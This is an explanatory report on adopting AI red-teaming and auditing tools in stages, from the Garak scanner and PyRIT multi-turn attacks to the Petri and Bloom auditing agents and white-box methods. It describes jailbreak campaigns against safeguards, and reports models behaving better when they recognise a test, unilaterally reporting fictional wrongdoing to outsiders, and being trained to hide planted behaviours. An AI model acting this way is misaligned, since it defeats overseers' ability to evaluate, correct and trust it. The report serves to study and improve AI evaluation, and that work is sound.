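# Staged Adoption of AI Red-Teaming Tools as Preparation for Frontier AI Audits

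## Red teaming, audits and the idea of adopting tools in stages

Red teaming an AI system means testing it by trying to make it fail or misbehave. The software for this ranges from free scanners that run a ready-made list of attacks to frameworks that need a programmer and a good deal of judgement. Security guides often advise staged adoption, in which a team takes up the tools in order of difficulty so that work with each one prepares it for the next. Most of the guides address companies that test their own chatbots and AI agents.

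Auditing the developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, is harder, and other people depend on the results. Whether adopting tools in stages can prepare a team for this work depends on two easily confused questions: whether practice on easier tools makes the team better at finding problems, and whether it gives people outside the team good reason to believe what the team reports.

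### One claim, checked three ways

The claim that an AI model will not help anyone carry out a cyberattack needs to be more specific before anyone can test it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, is an example. Defenders and attackers use many of the same skills, so Anthropic does not try to block all cybersecurity work. Instead, it trains classifiers, which are models that label what a user is doing, to distinguish four categories of use. According to the trade publication IT Brief New Zealand, the safeguards should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware and data theft, and "high-risk dual use", such as exploit development and penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission). The testable claim is therefore that the classifiers catch requests in the blocked categories, even when a user disguises them.

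A red team attacks that claim directly. SC Media reported in June 2026 that a public bug bounty on Fable 5, which rewarded outsiders for breaking its safeguards, drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of effort. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks harmful requests of all kinds. Two jailbreaks worked on particular tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and more dual-use. An outside partner also found that the final version did not comply with any single-turn (one message and one reply) request related to cyberattacks.

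A working jailbreak refutes the claim for at least one case. A failed search is weaker evidence, since it shows only that these people did not get through with these methods in the time they had. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, although two models released six months apart differed fortyfold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain malicious requests. The single-turn result is also limited because, as OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from an open security community, warns, resistance to single messages does not predict behaviour over a long session. A constraint that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth. The institute's red-teamers did find a universal jailbreak for another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that drew out prohibited content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI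 had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and it produces a figure that people can compare across models. To test the cyberattack claim, an evaluator might send a fixed set of requests and count refusals, or set hacking tasks and count how many the model solves. Anthropic did the latter. Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5, scored far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. Fable 5 scored about level with Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detect cyber work and switch the system to that older model. These results support the claim that Fable 5 gives no more help than Opus 4.8 on these tasks, which is weaker than the claim that it gives no help.

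Red teaming and evaluation complement each other. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* warns against treating the examples a red team finds as a measure of how common a harm is. In practice the two are hard to separate, and CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, treats red teaming as one method of evaluation. A scanner that runs a fixed list of attacks and counts the successes could be called either red teaming or evaluation.

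An audit starts from the company rather than the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. An auditor of the Fable 5 claim would ask questions that prompting the model can't answer, such as whether the tested classifiers were the ones running in production and whether the company left out unfavourable results. The auditor would also ask who, inside the company or among its customers, can use the model without the classifiers, and how well the company guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), since a thief with a copy could run it without the classifiers.

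The answers would also go out of date quickly. Anthropic relaxed the safeguards for the later Fable 5.1 to permit some vulnerability discovery, so an auditor's conclusion about Fable 5 would not automatically carry over. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the explicit conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

The argument for bringing in outside assessors is that a company has the access to check its own claims but also has a conflict of interest, because it has a product to sell. Outside assessors may not have that conflict, but they often lack the access they need to judge the claims.

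### Access and error rates

Black-box access lets a tester only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party evaluators currently work this way. White-box access also lets the tester examine the model's weights, architecture and training data, and its internal activity as it computes an answer. Grey-box access falls between the two and might include the model's written reasoning or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. These terms describe access to the model only, so an audit team with black-box access might still read board minutes, interview staff and inspect computing records.

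Two figures describe how good a tester is. The detection rate is the share of real problems that a team or tool finds. The false alarm rate is the share of sound targets that it wrongly reports as flawed. Each is close to useless without the other, because a team that declares every model flawed has a perfect detection rate.

Suppose a team examines twenty models, ten flawed and ten sound, and flags eight of the flawed ones and three of the sound ones. Its detection rate is 80% and its false alarm rate is 30%. If the same team examined 200 models of which only ten were flawed, at those rates it would flag eight of the flawed models and about 57 of the 190 sound ones, so only about one in eight flagged models would actually be flawed. Its all-clears would be much more reliable, because only two of the 135 models it passed would be flawed. Whether such a team is good enough depends on how common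 flaws are and whether a missed flaw or a false alarm does more harm.

Red-teaming tools usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks scored as having produced the unwanted output. This rate describes one target under one list of attacks. It does not show how many weaknesses the list missed, so it does not measure the skill of the people who ran it. A team cannot learn its detection rate, the share of existing flaws it finds, from running scanners alone, because somebody has to know the flaws beforehand. Researchers usually arrange this by planting a flaw in a model during training.

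### The usual order of tools, and who recommends it

Pieced together from several guides and from the tools now available, the usual progression runs like this:

1. An automated scanner, such as Garak from the chipmaker Nvidia, which sends a stock of known attacks to a model.
2. A framework for multi-turn attacks, such as Microsoft's PyRIT, which can use one AI model to attack another over a whole conversation and adapt to its replies.
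3. Auditing agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out an investigation of a target model.
4. Work with model internals, which needs white-box access.

The advice is most explicit about the first two steps. Best AI Security Tools' *AI Red Teaming Tools*, a guide on a product-comparison site, recommends starting with Garak or Promptfoo because both are free and quick to integrate, adding PyRIT once readers need custom attacks, and buying a commercial platform if they lack the staff to maintain their own. William (2026), in *Which open-source AI red teaming tools are worth using?* on the website of the security vendor Akto, likewise calls Garak the easiest starting point for scanning a model. cph-sec's *Building an AI Red Team Program*, a practitioner's handbook, also covers more advanced stages. Its four levels are waiting for user reports, yearly outside assessments, continuous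 scans with Garak and PyRIT, and an in-house team that develops new attacks against model weights. None of these sequences includes auditing agents.

The most detailed set of stages comes from a company that makes one of the tools. Promptfoo's *AI Red Teaming for complete first-timers* sets out six levels, from no testing at level zero to "comprehensive AI assurance", and a column headed "Promptfoo Fit" matches every level above zero to features of the product. Higher levels build testing more firmly into the organisation, first through saved test cases, then through automatic checks on each software change, and then through links to risk registers and compliance. These steps are worthwhile, but a team could reach the top level without getting any better at finding a flaw that its test cases do not cover.

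Organisations with less to sell also propose staged approaches. The training organisation SANS Institute (2026) has published a stage-by-stage maturity model for AI security as a whole. *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, suggests a workflow for AI agents that starts with PyRIT and then adds records of what the agent did, though PyRIT comes second in another sequence. The Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found that PyRIT is hard for beginners to learn and relies on an expert to direct the strategy and interpret the findings.

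Microsoft (2025) tried to ease that learning curve with an AI Red Teaming Agent for both experts and newcomers, which sorts attacks into easy, moderate and difficult. The labels grade the complexity of the attack technique rather than set an order for learning, and a beginner can launch attacks of all three grades with one command.

Others recommend a different order, or none. Microsoft's planning guide recommends that people first do open-ended red teaming by hand to discover which harms matter, and only then move to automation and systematic measurement. After surveying 23 tools and related resources, CSET concluded that no tool suits everyone and that teams should choose by threat model (who might attack, how, and with what consequences) and by the testers' abilities. Its survey partly supports adopting tools in stages. Garak is convenient but largely fixed in what it tests, whereas Inspect,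 the UK institute's framework, is flexible but requires testers to supply their own data and code. This is a good reason for a novice to begin with Garak, but it isn't evidence that using Garak teaches anyone to use Inspect well.

Tests can also be staged to save time and money, even if the same experts work on every tier. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025, describes three tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run. If they turn up something concerning, staff spend one to two weeks on tests with more manual work, and a worrying result there can lead to several weeks of full expert red teaming. The institute called it an open scientific question how far results from a lower tier can stand in for those from a higher one, since a cheap test may miss what an expensive one would catch. It is similarly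 unclear whether using a simpler tool prepares people for a harder one. These guides recommend starting with a scanner for ease of installation, cost and fit with existing workflows. Their advice may still be right, but none of them reports whether teams that began with a scanner later did better with a harder tool than teams that did not.

### When much depends on an audit

An audit becomes high-stakes when other people act on its result and a mistake is expensive or hard to undo. Brundage and colleagues list many groups that might act on an audit: businesses choosing a model, investors, insurers pricing a policy, regulators checking compliance and, eventually, governments checking whether a rival is keeping to an agreement. Release decisions already depend partly on outside testing. Before some launches, the UK institute and its American counterpart found safety problems that the developers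 then fixed.

Audit errors can do harm in either direction. If auditors miss a dangerous capability and the developer publishes the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. A false alarm can delay a sound product or, under an international agreement, amount to accusing a government of cheating. The more companies rely on the same audit, the further an error spreads, because every company building on the audited model inherits it.

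Mistakes are easier to recover from in ordinary product testing. The cph-sec handbook recommends turning every successful attack into a permanent automatic check, so even a problem found late improves the next round. This is much of the appeal of staged adoption for auditors, who can make their beginners' mistakes where they do little harm. The required standard also rises with the use. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can give. At the top level, the auditor must be able to rule out material deception by the company, which can't be practiced by scanning a cooperative colleague's chatbot.

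### Competence and credibility

A competent team finds most of the real problems without raising too many false alarms. A team is credible if outsiders have good reason to accept its results even though they cannot repeat the work.

Skill at red teaming and credibility with outsiders don't always go together. A developer's own red team may know its model better than anyone else and still fail to convince a regulator, because its employer profits from a clean result. A small independent group may be just as skilled but unable to demonstrate it if its contracts forbid publication. A person can also pass an exam on configuring PyRIT without being able to investigate a model that misbehaves in an unfamiliar way. Brundage and colleagues worry about auditing becoming a "checkbox exercise", which would produce certificates that don't show whether the holder has this ability.

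Practice with feedback plausibly builds competence, but credibility also requires safeguards such as disclosure of financial ties, limits on a company's freedom to pick a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. Sales material tends to blur this distinction. For example, Promptfoo tells beginners that red teaming "shows maturity to auditors and regulators", which treats having a testing programme as evidence that the programme works. CSET observes that people who assemble red teams currently judge human testers by education, career and reputation, which are noisy signals. A badge for completing the last stage of tool adoption would be another noisy signal unless someone had checked that badge holders find more of the flaws in a system than other testers do.

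## How the tools work, from scanners to auditing agents

Most red-teaming tools send inputs to a target model, record the replies and score them. They differ mainly in how much of the test they generate as it runs. Scanners mostly follow a fixed list, while auditing agents generate the whole situation, including the people and software that the target deals with. The more a tool generates, the harder its scores are to interpret, so much of the skill a user needs is in checking scores.

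### Garak: fixed attacks and automatic detectors

To run Garak, a user needs a command line, the name of the target model and usually an access key. NVIDIA's description of the tool, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, lists more than 190 probes, which are sets of prompts each designed to provoke one kind of failure, such as leaking training data or obeying instructions hidden in a document. Garak runs every active probe by default. It can also alter the prompts before sending them, for instance by translating or encoding them.

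A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so Garak collects five answers to each prompt by default. It passes each answer to a detector, a small program that checks whether the failure occurred. Some detectors look for keywords and others use a classifier.

Garak then prints a line for each pairing of a probe and a detector, showing how many answers out of the total were acceptable. It also saves a list of the attempts that worked and a full report containing every prompt, reply, model setting and verdict. Garak's *FAQ*, part of an older user guide, refers auditors to the full report to see what a team tested. The FAQ answers "No" to whether Garak's results have scientific validity, because scores from different probes do not share a scale. A model that passes 90% of one probe and 70% of another may have faced harder prompts in the second.

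Garak now also offers a relative score, which shows how many standard deviations the target's pass rate is above or below the average for a reference set of recent models. Garak's *Calibration* page warns that a model can score well on this measure and still perform badly. For example, if the reference models pass a probe 30% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a target that passes 45% of the time scores +1.5. Garak labels that score much better than average, although 55% of the attacks succeeded. An auditor deciding whether the model is safe enough for a particular use needs that absolute failure rate.

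Running Garak takes little skill, but interpreting its results takes more because the user has to find out how each detector identifies failures and whether those failures would matter in the product.

### PyRIT: conversations that adapt to the target

A PyRIT user normally writes a short program that specifies the target, the opening prompts or a goal, an attack strategy and a scorer. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that PyRIT has no official curated library of attack patterns, so users have to develop their own prompt sets. Components called converters can translate, rephrase or otherwise rewrite a prompt before PyRIT sends it.

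In a multi-turn attack, an attacker model receives the goal and writes an opening message. The target replies, and a scorer model judges whether the reply achieves the goal and, if not, whether the conversation is worth continuing. The attacker then reads the reply and tries again, until it succeeds or reaches a limit. PyRIT stores the conversations and scores but doesn't produce a finished report, so the user has to interpret them.

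The user can edit the instructions for both the attacker and the scorer, which makes much better tests possible but can also introduce new mistakes. If the user describes the goal loosely, the scorer may mark a reply as a successful attack even though it wouldn't help anyone do harm.

PyRIT can also test AI agents only in limited ways, because it does not natively run an agent or its tools. A tester can use PyRIT to send the target a message saying that it now has administrator rights and see whether the model accepts the claim, but this test cannot show whether the software around the model would have opened a restricted database. The Alliance therefore describes the roles and permissions in such tests as simulated.

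### Inspect and Moonshot: running and recording evaluations

Inspect and Moonshot let a team run many kinds of test in the same way and keep comparable records. An Inspect evaluation has a dataset of questions or tasks, a solver and a scorer. The solver is the procedure the target model uses to attempt each task, which can be a single reply or many steps with tools. The user writes or borrows these parts and chooses the target model. Inspect then runs the evaluation and logs each attempt, which the user can read message by message in a viewer.

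Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, requires less programming. It packages datasets and scoring methods into "recipes" and groups these into "cookbooks", which a user can run from a web page. It also has a red-teaming mode in which a tester sends one prompt to several models and compares the replies.

Learning Inspect helps testers at the next stage, when they use the auditing agent Petri. According to Petri's documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version runs on Inspect, and users start audits and view results with Inspect's ordinary commands, so a tester who knows Inspect can already do both. The documentation describes this experience as useful but not necessary.

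### How often the scoring is wrong

An attack success rate depends on how the scanner judges which attacks succeeded. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, were the first to compare several scanners on this point. They ran about 5,000 prompts from Garak, PyRIT and two other tools against four models and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand. Garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks was as high as 37%. PyRIT, which used a language model as its scorer, was the most reliable overall, although its margin of error reached about 23% for multi-turn attacks on one target, a category with only 20 prompts.

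Some of the mistakes were crude. One keyword detector treated a target's offer to write unethical content as a refusal because the reply contained the word "unethical". Language models made subtler errors. In one case, a target refused and gave a harmful answer in the same message. The scorer detected the harmful part but marked the attack as a failure because it treated any refusal as decisive.

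Those results describe 2024 versions of the tools. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested a much later version of Garak on three models, with about 23,000 replies in 25 attack categories. Garak's own detectors scored every reply, as did a judge model given a general description of a successful attack. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 categories, and on more than half in six. To find out which was right, the researchers used another AI model as a reference. Across the 22 categories, Garak's detectors matched the reference 72% of the time and the judge model 89%.

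These percentages are approximate. The reference, itself a language model, matched a human (the paper's first author) on 93% of 200 replies, so it makes some mistakes. The judge model may make some of the same ones, which would make it look more accurate than it is. The 72% also excludes the three categories in which the detectors and the judge nearly always agreed.

The average hides some very large errors. Garak's detectors were right about 21% of the time on malware generation and 2% of the time on a probe that tests whether a model goes along with false claims. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would do far better than 2%, so the detector and the reference must have used almost opposite definitions of success. A user who read ten transcripts from that probe would probably have noticed the mismatch.

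Replacing the few worst detectors with the judge model raised overall scoring accuracy to about 82% for an extra 15 cents a scan. Replacing all of them cost $5.25 a scan and was slightly less accurate than replacing 17, because Garak's own detectors were more accurate in four categories. A tester therefore has to check the scorer for each kind of attack. Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes how to do this using precision (the share of reported hits that are real) and recall (another name for the detection rate).

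Another test of judge models gave a far worse result. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers at the Technical University of Munich and the Canadian institute Mila collected more than 6,600 human labels on the replies of four open models under attack. Four established safety judges did little better than guessing. The humans labelled only replies that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The four judges were also smaller and older than the one Erez and colleagues used. These differences help explain the gap between this result and the 89%. The finding is therefore not an error rate for all replies, but it covers the ones that matter most to an attack success rate, which is based on the number of flagged replies.

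The study also shows that an inaccurate judge can make a weak attack look strong. The Best-of-N attack tries many slightly altered versions of a prompt and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful, so each extra try is another chance for the judge to be wrong. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives. Using four judges did not solve the problem, because on some behaviours they all agreed on the wrong answer.

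### Why attack success rates often cannot be compared

Even with a perfect scorer, two attack success rates may measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons fail for this reason. Their clearest example is the number of tries. If a harmful request has probability *p* of succeeding on one try, the probability of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1%, this probability is about 10% for ten tries and 98% for 392.

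The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison, in which a research team used its own method to collect 392 replies to each request and counted the request as a success based on a single chosen reply. For a rival method, the team collected one reply per request. It reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for the rival, and concluded that its own was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each of a set of harmful requests, unaltered, 50 times to a Llama 2 model with the randomness of its replies turned up, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the gap isn't exact, but much of the apparent success of jailbreak methods may come from repeated attempts.

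Success rates from Garak and PyRIT are not directly comparable. Garak counts each reply separately, whereas a PyRIT attack can keep trying until something works. If each try has a 1% chance of success, Garak would report a success rate of about 1%, while a PyRIT loop of up to 50 tries would succeed about 40% of the time. A team that moves from Garak to PyRIT might mistake this increase for an improvement in its red teaming.

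The choice of prompts can also make a comparison misleading. In one published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. An answer to that request counts toward the attack success rate even though it is harmless.

Finally, a judge can make different errors on different targets. In one of the paper's examples, half the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly, but it reports a success rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. The table shows error counts that produce those figures.

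| Out of 100 attacks on each system | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that truly succeed | 50 | 50 |
| True successes that the judge counts | 38 | 45 |
| Failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts | 8 | 15 |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks less safe only because the judge flags its replies as harmful more readily. A tester who knows the judge's detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f* for a system can calculate the true rate of harmful replies as (reported rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*). For System A, that is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16), or 50%. To estimate *d* and *f*, someone has to label a sample of that system's replies by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target and each attack method, which they say researchers rarely do.

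### Petri: an agent that invents the test

A Petri user starts with a seed instruction, a paragraph in ordinary English that describes a situation and a behaviour to look for. One built-in seed concerns a user in a manic episode and tests whether the target model flatters them. An auditor model uses the seed to plan the test, writes the target's standing instructions and plays the user. It can also invent tools, such as an email account, and make up the results when the target uses them. If an approach doesn't work, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then reads the transcript. For each of the current version's 38 built-in scoring dimensions, it gives a score from 1 to 10 and a written justification that cites particular messages.

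For the first release in October 2025, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic called the evaluation very provisional, and Sonnet 4.5 often speculated that it was being tested, which made the comparison harder to interpret.

The run was more informative about particular behaviours. Some models that found evidence of wrongdoing at a fictional company tried to report it to outsiders. Anthropic then changed one feature of the story at a time and found that models did this much less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act. Some still tried when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean, so they seemed to be reacting partly to the way the story was written. A whistleblowing score alone would not have revealed this, which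 is one reason Anthropic advises users to read the transcripts carefully as well as track the numbers.

A target that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, addressed this with rewritten seeds and a new classifier. The new seeds include more concrete detail and make opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious. The classifier checks each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it and sends back any that look implausible for rewriting. On Claude models, the new seeds alone cut the rate at which targets showed awareness of the test by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a rate of 20% of transcripts would fall to about 10% with both changes.

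Anthropic refined these measures using the suspicion that targets voiced in their reasoning. It expected them to reduce unspoken suspicion too but had no concrete evidence of how much. The changes also led several models to take less unprompted initiative. Staff read the transcripts and found that this was probably because some targets had missed the opportunities, which now came later and were surrounded by mundane material. A low score could therefore mean either that the target resisted temptation or that it didn't notice the opportunity.

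Later in 2026, Anthropic released a third version and handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. This version separates the auditor from the target so users can adjust each independently. An add-on called Dish tests the model with the system prompt and surrounding software it would have in real use, which removes many of the clues that it is being tested.

Users still have to choose the settings. According to Meridian Labs, the realism filter is off by default, so a newcomer's standard audit runs without it. A full run covers more than 170 seeds with up to 30 turns each, and typically takes a few hours and costs a noticeable amount in usage fees.

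### Bloom: measuring one behaviour

Petri tests for many kinds of concerning behaviour in scenarios that the user describes. Bloom, also from Anthropic, measures how often one behaviour occurs. The user supplies a description of the behaviour, example conversations if available, and a configuration file. One AI agent works out what to measure, another writes scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, and a third simulates the user and the tools in each scenario. A judge model then scores the transcripts. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations in which the behaviour scored at least 7 out of 10.

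Bloom writes new scenarios on every run, which makes it harder for developers to train a model specifically to pass the test. This also makes an elicitation rate meaningless without the configuration used to produce it, and Anthropic asks users to cite the two together. In a study of whether models favour themselves when making choices, changing the number of examples or the length of the conversations altered the rates but mostly preserved the ranking of the models. It is therefore safer to claim that one model shows a behaviour more than another than to claim how often either shows it.

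The scores depend heavily on which model acts as judge. Anthropic staff scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models, using a rank correlation, in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B reached only 0.23. Forty transcripts is a small sample, and the judges might rank differently on other behaviours, but a team that switched to a cheaper judge could get scores that have little relation to a person's.

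### White-box tools: looking inside the target

Garak, PyRIT, Petri and Bloom can all work with only the target model's replies. White-box tools need the model's weights, or at least its activations. Activations are lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer as it processes text, and people can't understand them just by reading them.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that helps to break down the target's activations. Researchers train it to rebuild them from a large set of components, called features, using only a few at a time. They then give each feature a label, such as "flattery" or "computer code", based on the passages that activate it most strongly. An auditor can see which features are active when the target gives a suspicious answer. The labels are guesses, though, so a feature labelled "deception" might respond to any story about lying.

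A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to some trait. Researchers often find one by subtracting the model's average activations on one kind of text from its averages on a contrasting kind. They can then add or subtract the vector while the model runs and watch how its behaviour changes. For example, an auditor might suppress a direction linked to suspicion of being tested and see whether the model starts to behave worse. Adding a large vector in any direction can garble a model's output, so careful experimenters also try random vectors of the same size for comparison.

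An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. An auditor could ask what goal the other model is pursuing or what it is leaving out. This is much easier than inspecting thousands of features, but the oracle can give fluent but wrong answers, and the auditor needs separate evidence to catch them.

### Which skills carry over

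Reading transcripts is useful with every black-box tool. Someone who has found refusals in Garak's list of successful attacks will know to look for the same mistake in PyRIT's conversations and Petri's audits. Petri's transcripts are harder to read because they may have 30 turns and several branches, and the reader has to judge the auditor's conduct as well as the target's.

Testers check the scorer in almost the same way with each tool, from a keyword detector to Bloom's judge. They label a sample by hand, compare the labels with the tool's verdicts and calculate how often the tool misses real failures or reports false ones, though labeling a whole conversation takes longer than labeling a single reply. Testers also need to log their settings at every stage, but the list grows from one tool to the next. With Garak, it includes the software version, the probes and the number of answers per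 prompt. PyRIT adds the attacker's instructions and the limit on tries, and Petri adds the seeds, the auditor and judge models and the realism filter.

A team can use Garak without learning these habits. One that looks only at the pass rates, even for years, would bring little to PyRIT beyond some familiarity with common attacks.

Each stage also requires new skills. PyRIT users need to program and to write precise goals and scoring rules. Petri users need to design believable scenarios, notice when the target model recognises one as a test, and change one detail at a time to find what caused a behaviour. Work with model internals requires machine-learning engineering, some linear algebra and experience with controlled experiments. Petri gives some practice in experiments, but a team could become expert in all the black-box tools without ever working with a model's activations.

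## Theory: when practice on easier tests prepares a team for harder ones

A team that works through the tools in order will learn something at each stage. For that learning to prepare it for a frontier audit, four things have to be true:

1. Early tasks give prompt and accurate feedback.
2. The skills people learn on early tasks transfer to harder ones.
3. Mistakes on early tasks are cheap.
4. A team's record on early tasks predicts how well it will do later.

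Practice on easier tests makes a team much more competent only if the feedback is good and the skills transfer to harder tests. A team's record of past results matters most to outsiders, who can see those results but not the team's skill.

### What a scanner leaves out

Experience makes some professionals more accurate and others only more confident. Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein studied how experienced firefighters make good decisions. They expected to disagree about expertise, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The situation must offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what the person is judging. The person must also have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

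Nurses who care for critically ill newborns can meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, and later results showed whether they were right. Long-range political forecasting is at the other extreme. In one long study, highly educated experts predicted no better than untrained newspaper readers.

AI red teaming includes some tasks with quick feedback and others with almost none. Someone who tries a jailbreak sees the reply within seconds and can often tell whether it worked, so people should get better at attacking models fairly quickly. Deciding that a model has no serious flaw is a different skill, and ordinary scanning gives almost no feedback on it. Suppose a chatbot resists 97% of Garak's attacks but leaks customer records whenever a user mentions a particular product, and no probe tests for this. Unless the team learns about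 the leak some other way, it will remember the scan as a success.

Another psychologist, Robin Hogarth, called learning environments "wicked" when feedback is missing or misleading, and "kind" when it is accurate and plentiful. Hogarth illustrated wicked environments with an early twentieth-century doctor in New York who was known for predicting typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. The predictions kept coming true because the doctor's hands were spreading the disease.

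Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, traced the problem to a mismatch between the setting where people learn and the setting where they use what they learned. They illustrated it with a manager who uses a test to select job candidates. Similar mismatches can arise in AI testing:

| Mismatch | In hiring | In AI testing |
|---|---|---|
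| Some cases are missing from the learning setting | The manager never sees how rejected candidates would have performed | The team never hears about the flaws its scanner missed |
| The later cases are a narrower group | The strongest candidates have stopped applying | The developer has already fixed the flaws that common scanners find |
| Something systematically alters the results | Selected candidates get excellent mentors | The target model recognises the test and behaves well |
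| The two settings have nothing in common | The manager judges candidates by their looks | The auditor judges a company's honesty by how well its chatbot resists jailbreaks |

More data of the same kind may not help when the easier tests differ systematically from the harder ones. A team could run a thousand scans and learn nothing about the flaws that none of them can detect. People also tend to assume that the two kinds of test match, partly because it is hard to know how to correct for cases they have never seen.

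The team's confidence is a poor warning signal. Kahneman and Klein found that people have no reliable internal way to tell a sound intuition from a faulty one. People often feel confident because their evidence is consistent, even when it is weak and repetitive. A team could easily mistake five clean scans that use overlapping lists of attacks for five independent reasons to believe that a model is safe.

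Planted behaviours can supply the missing feedback, because whoever planted them can tell the team what it missed. Hogarth and colleagues recommend deliberately creating kind environments. In their earlier work, people who watched simulated outcomes one after another gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. A practice set for auditors should also include sound models, so that the team learns about its false alarms.

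### Whether the skills transfer

Good feedback makes people better at the task they are practising. Whether they also get better at a harder task depends partly on how the training moves between the two. *Understanding the Impact of Training on Performance* (Plott, McDermott and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army Research Institute, pooled experiments on six training methods. It compared trainees' performance on a later task with that of people who had trained without the method or with less of it.

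Raising the difficulty on a fixed schedule reduced trainees' later performance by 23%. Raising it in response to each trainee's progress gave a 36% advantage over the fixed schedule. A programme that gives everyone three months on Garak and then moves them all to PyRIT follows a fixed schedule. The results support moving people on when their performance justifies it, which requires a measure of performance other than the number of scans they have run.

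Another method, called training wheels, prevents early errors by locking some of a program's functions or by giving trainees worked solutions. It improved performance by 56% on tasks similar to the training but gave no benefit on more complex ones. Scanners are similar in that their ready-made attacks and detectors remove many of the choices a user could get wrong. If the comparison holds, experience with one scanner will help a tester use another scanner more than it will help them design an investigation.

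Splitting a task into parts and practising each separately reduced later performance by 13% overall. It made no difference when the full task involved doing the parts one after another, but it reduced performance by 29% when people had to do them at the same time. Audits include both kinds of work. A tester can learn to check a scorer separately from learning to write a report, but in a live conversation with a target model, the tester has to form a theory about the model, plan the next message and watch for signs that the model is treating the conversation as a test, all at the same time. Practising the whole task while shifting attention between its parts raised later performance by 27%. For auditors, that could mean running small but complete audits from the beginning, concentrating on transcripts in one and on false alarms in the next.

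None of this research involved AI auditors, and some of the comparisons rest on few experiments. The benefit of gradually increasing difficulty also disappeared when researchers tested trainees after a delay, which matters for auditors who may not use a skill until months after learning it.

A medical trial shows how narrow a new skill can be. *Is there a benefit for anesthesiologists of adding difficult airway scenarios* (Cailleau, Geeraerts and colleagues, 2023) studied 86 anaesthetists who had little experience using a flexible camera to guide a breathing tube into place. One group practised on a simulated normal airway, typically about 12 times. The other practised once on a normal airway and then once on each of three difficult ones. Both groups then took a test on a normal airway and four difficult ones that neither group had seen.

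The group that had practised only on the normal airway, with twelve attempts, did better on the normal case, with a median score of 76% against 58%. The other group had made three attempts at difficult airways, but the two groups' scores on new difficult cases did not differ significantly. The pandemic stopped the trial early, and participants had practised each difficult case only once, so more repetition might have helped. The group that had practised on difficult airways rated one of the new ones as easier than the other group did, even though it did not score significantly better on that case, which is a small example of confidence growing faster than skill.

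A team that practises on easy targets can also learn to prefer the wrong tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI auditing agent on 56 models with planted behaviours. On the models easiest to audit, giving the agent white-box tools raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against admitting their behaviour, the same tools lowered it by nearly four percentage points. The agent did not learn from one audit to the next, so this is evidence about tools rather than training. But a human team that had practised only on the easy models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which tools to use on the hard ones.

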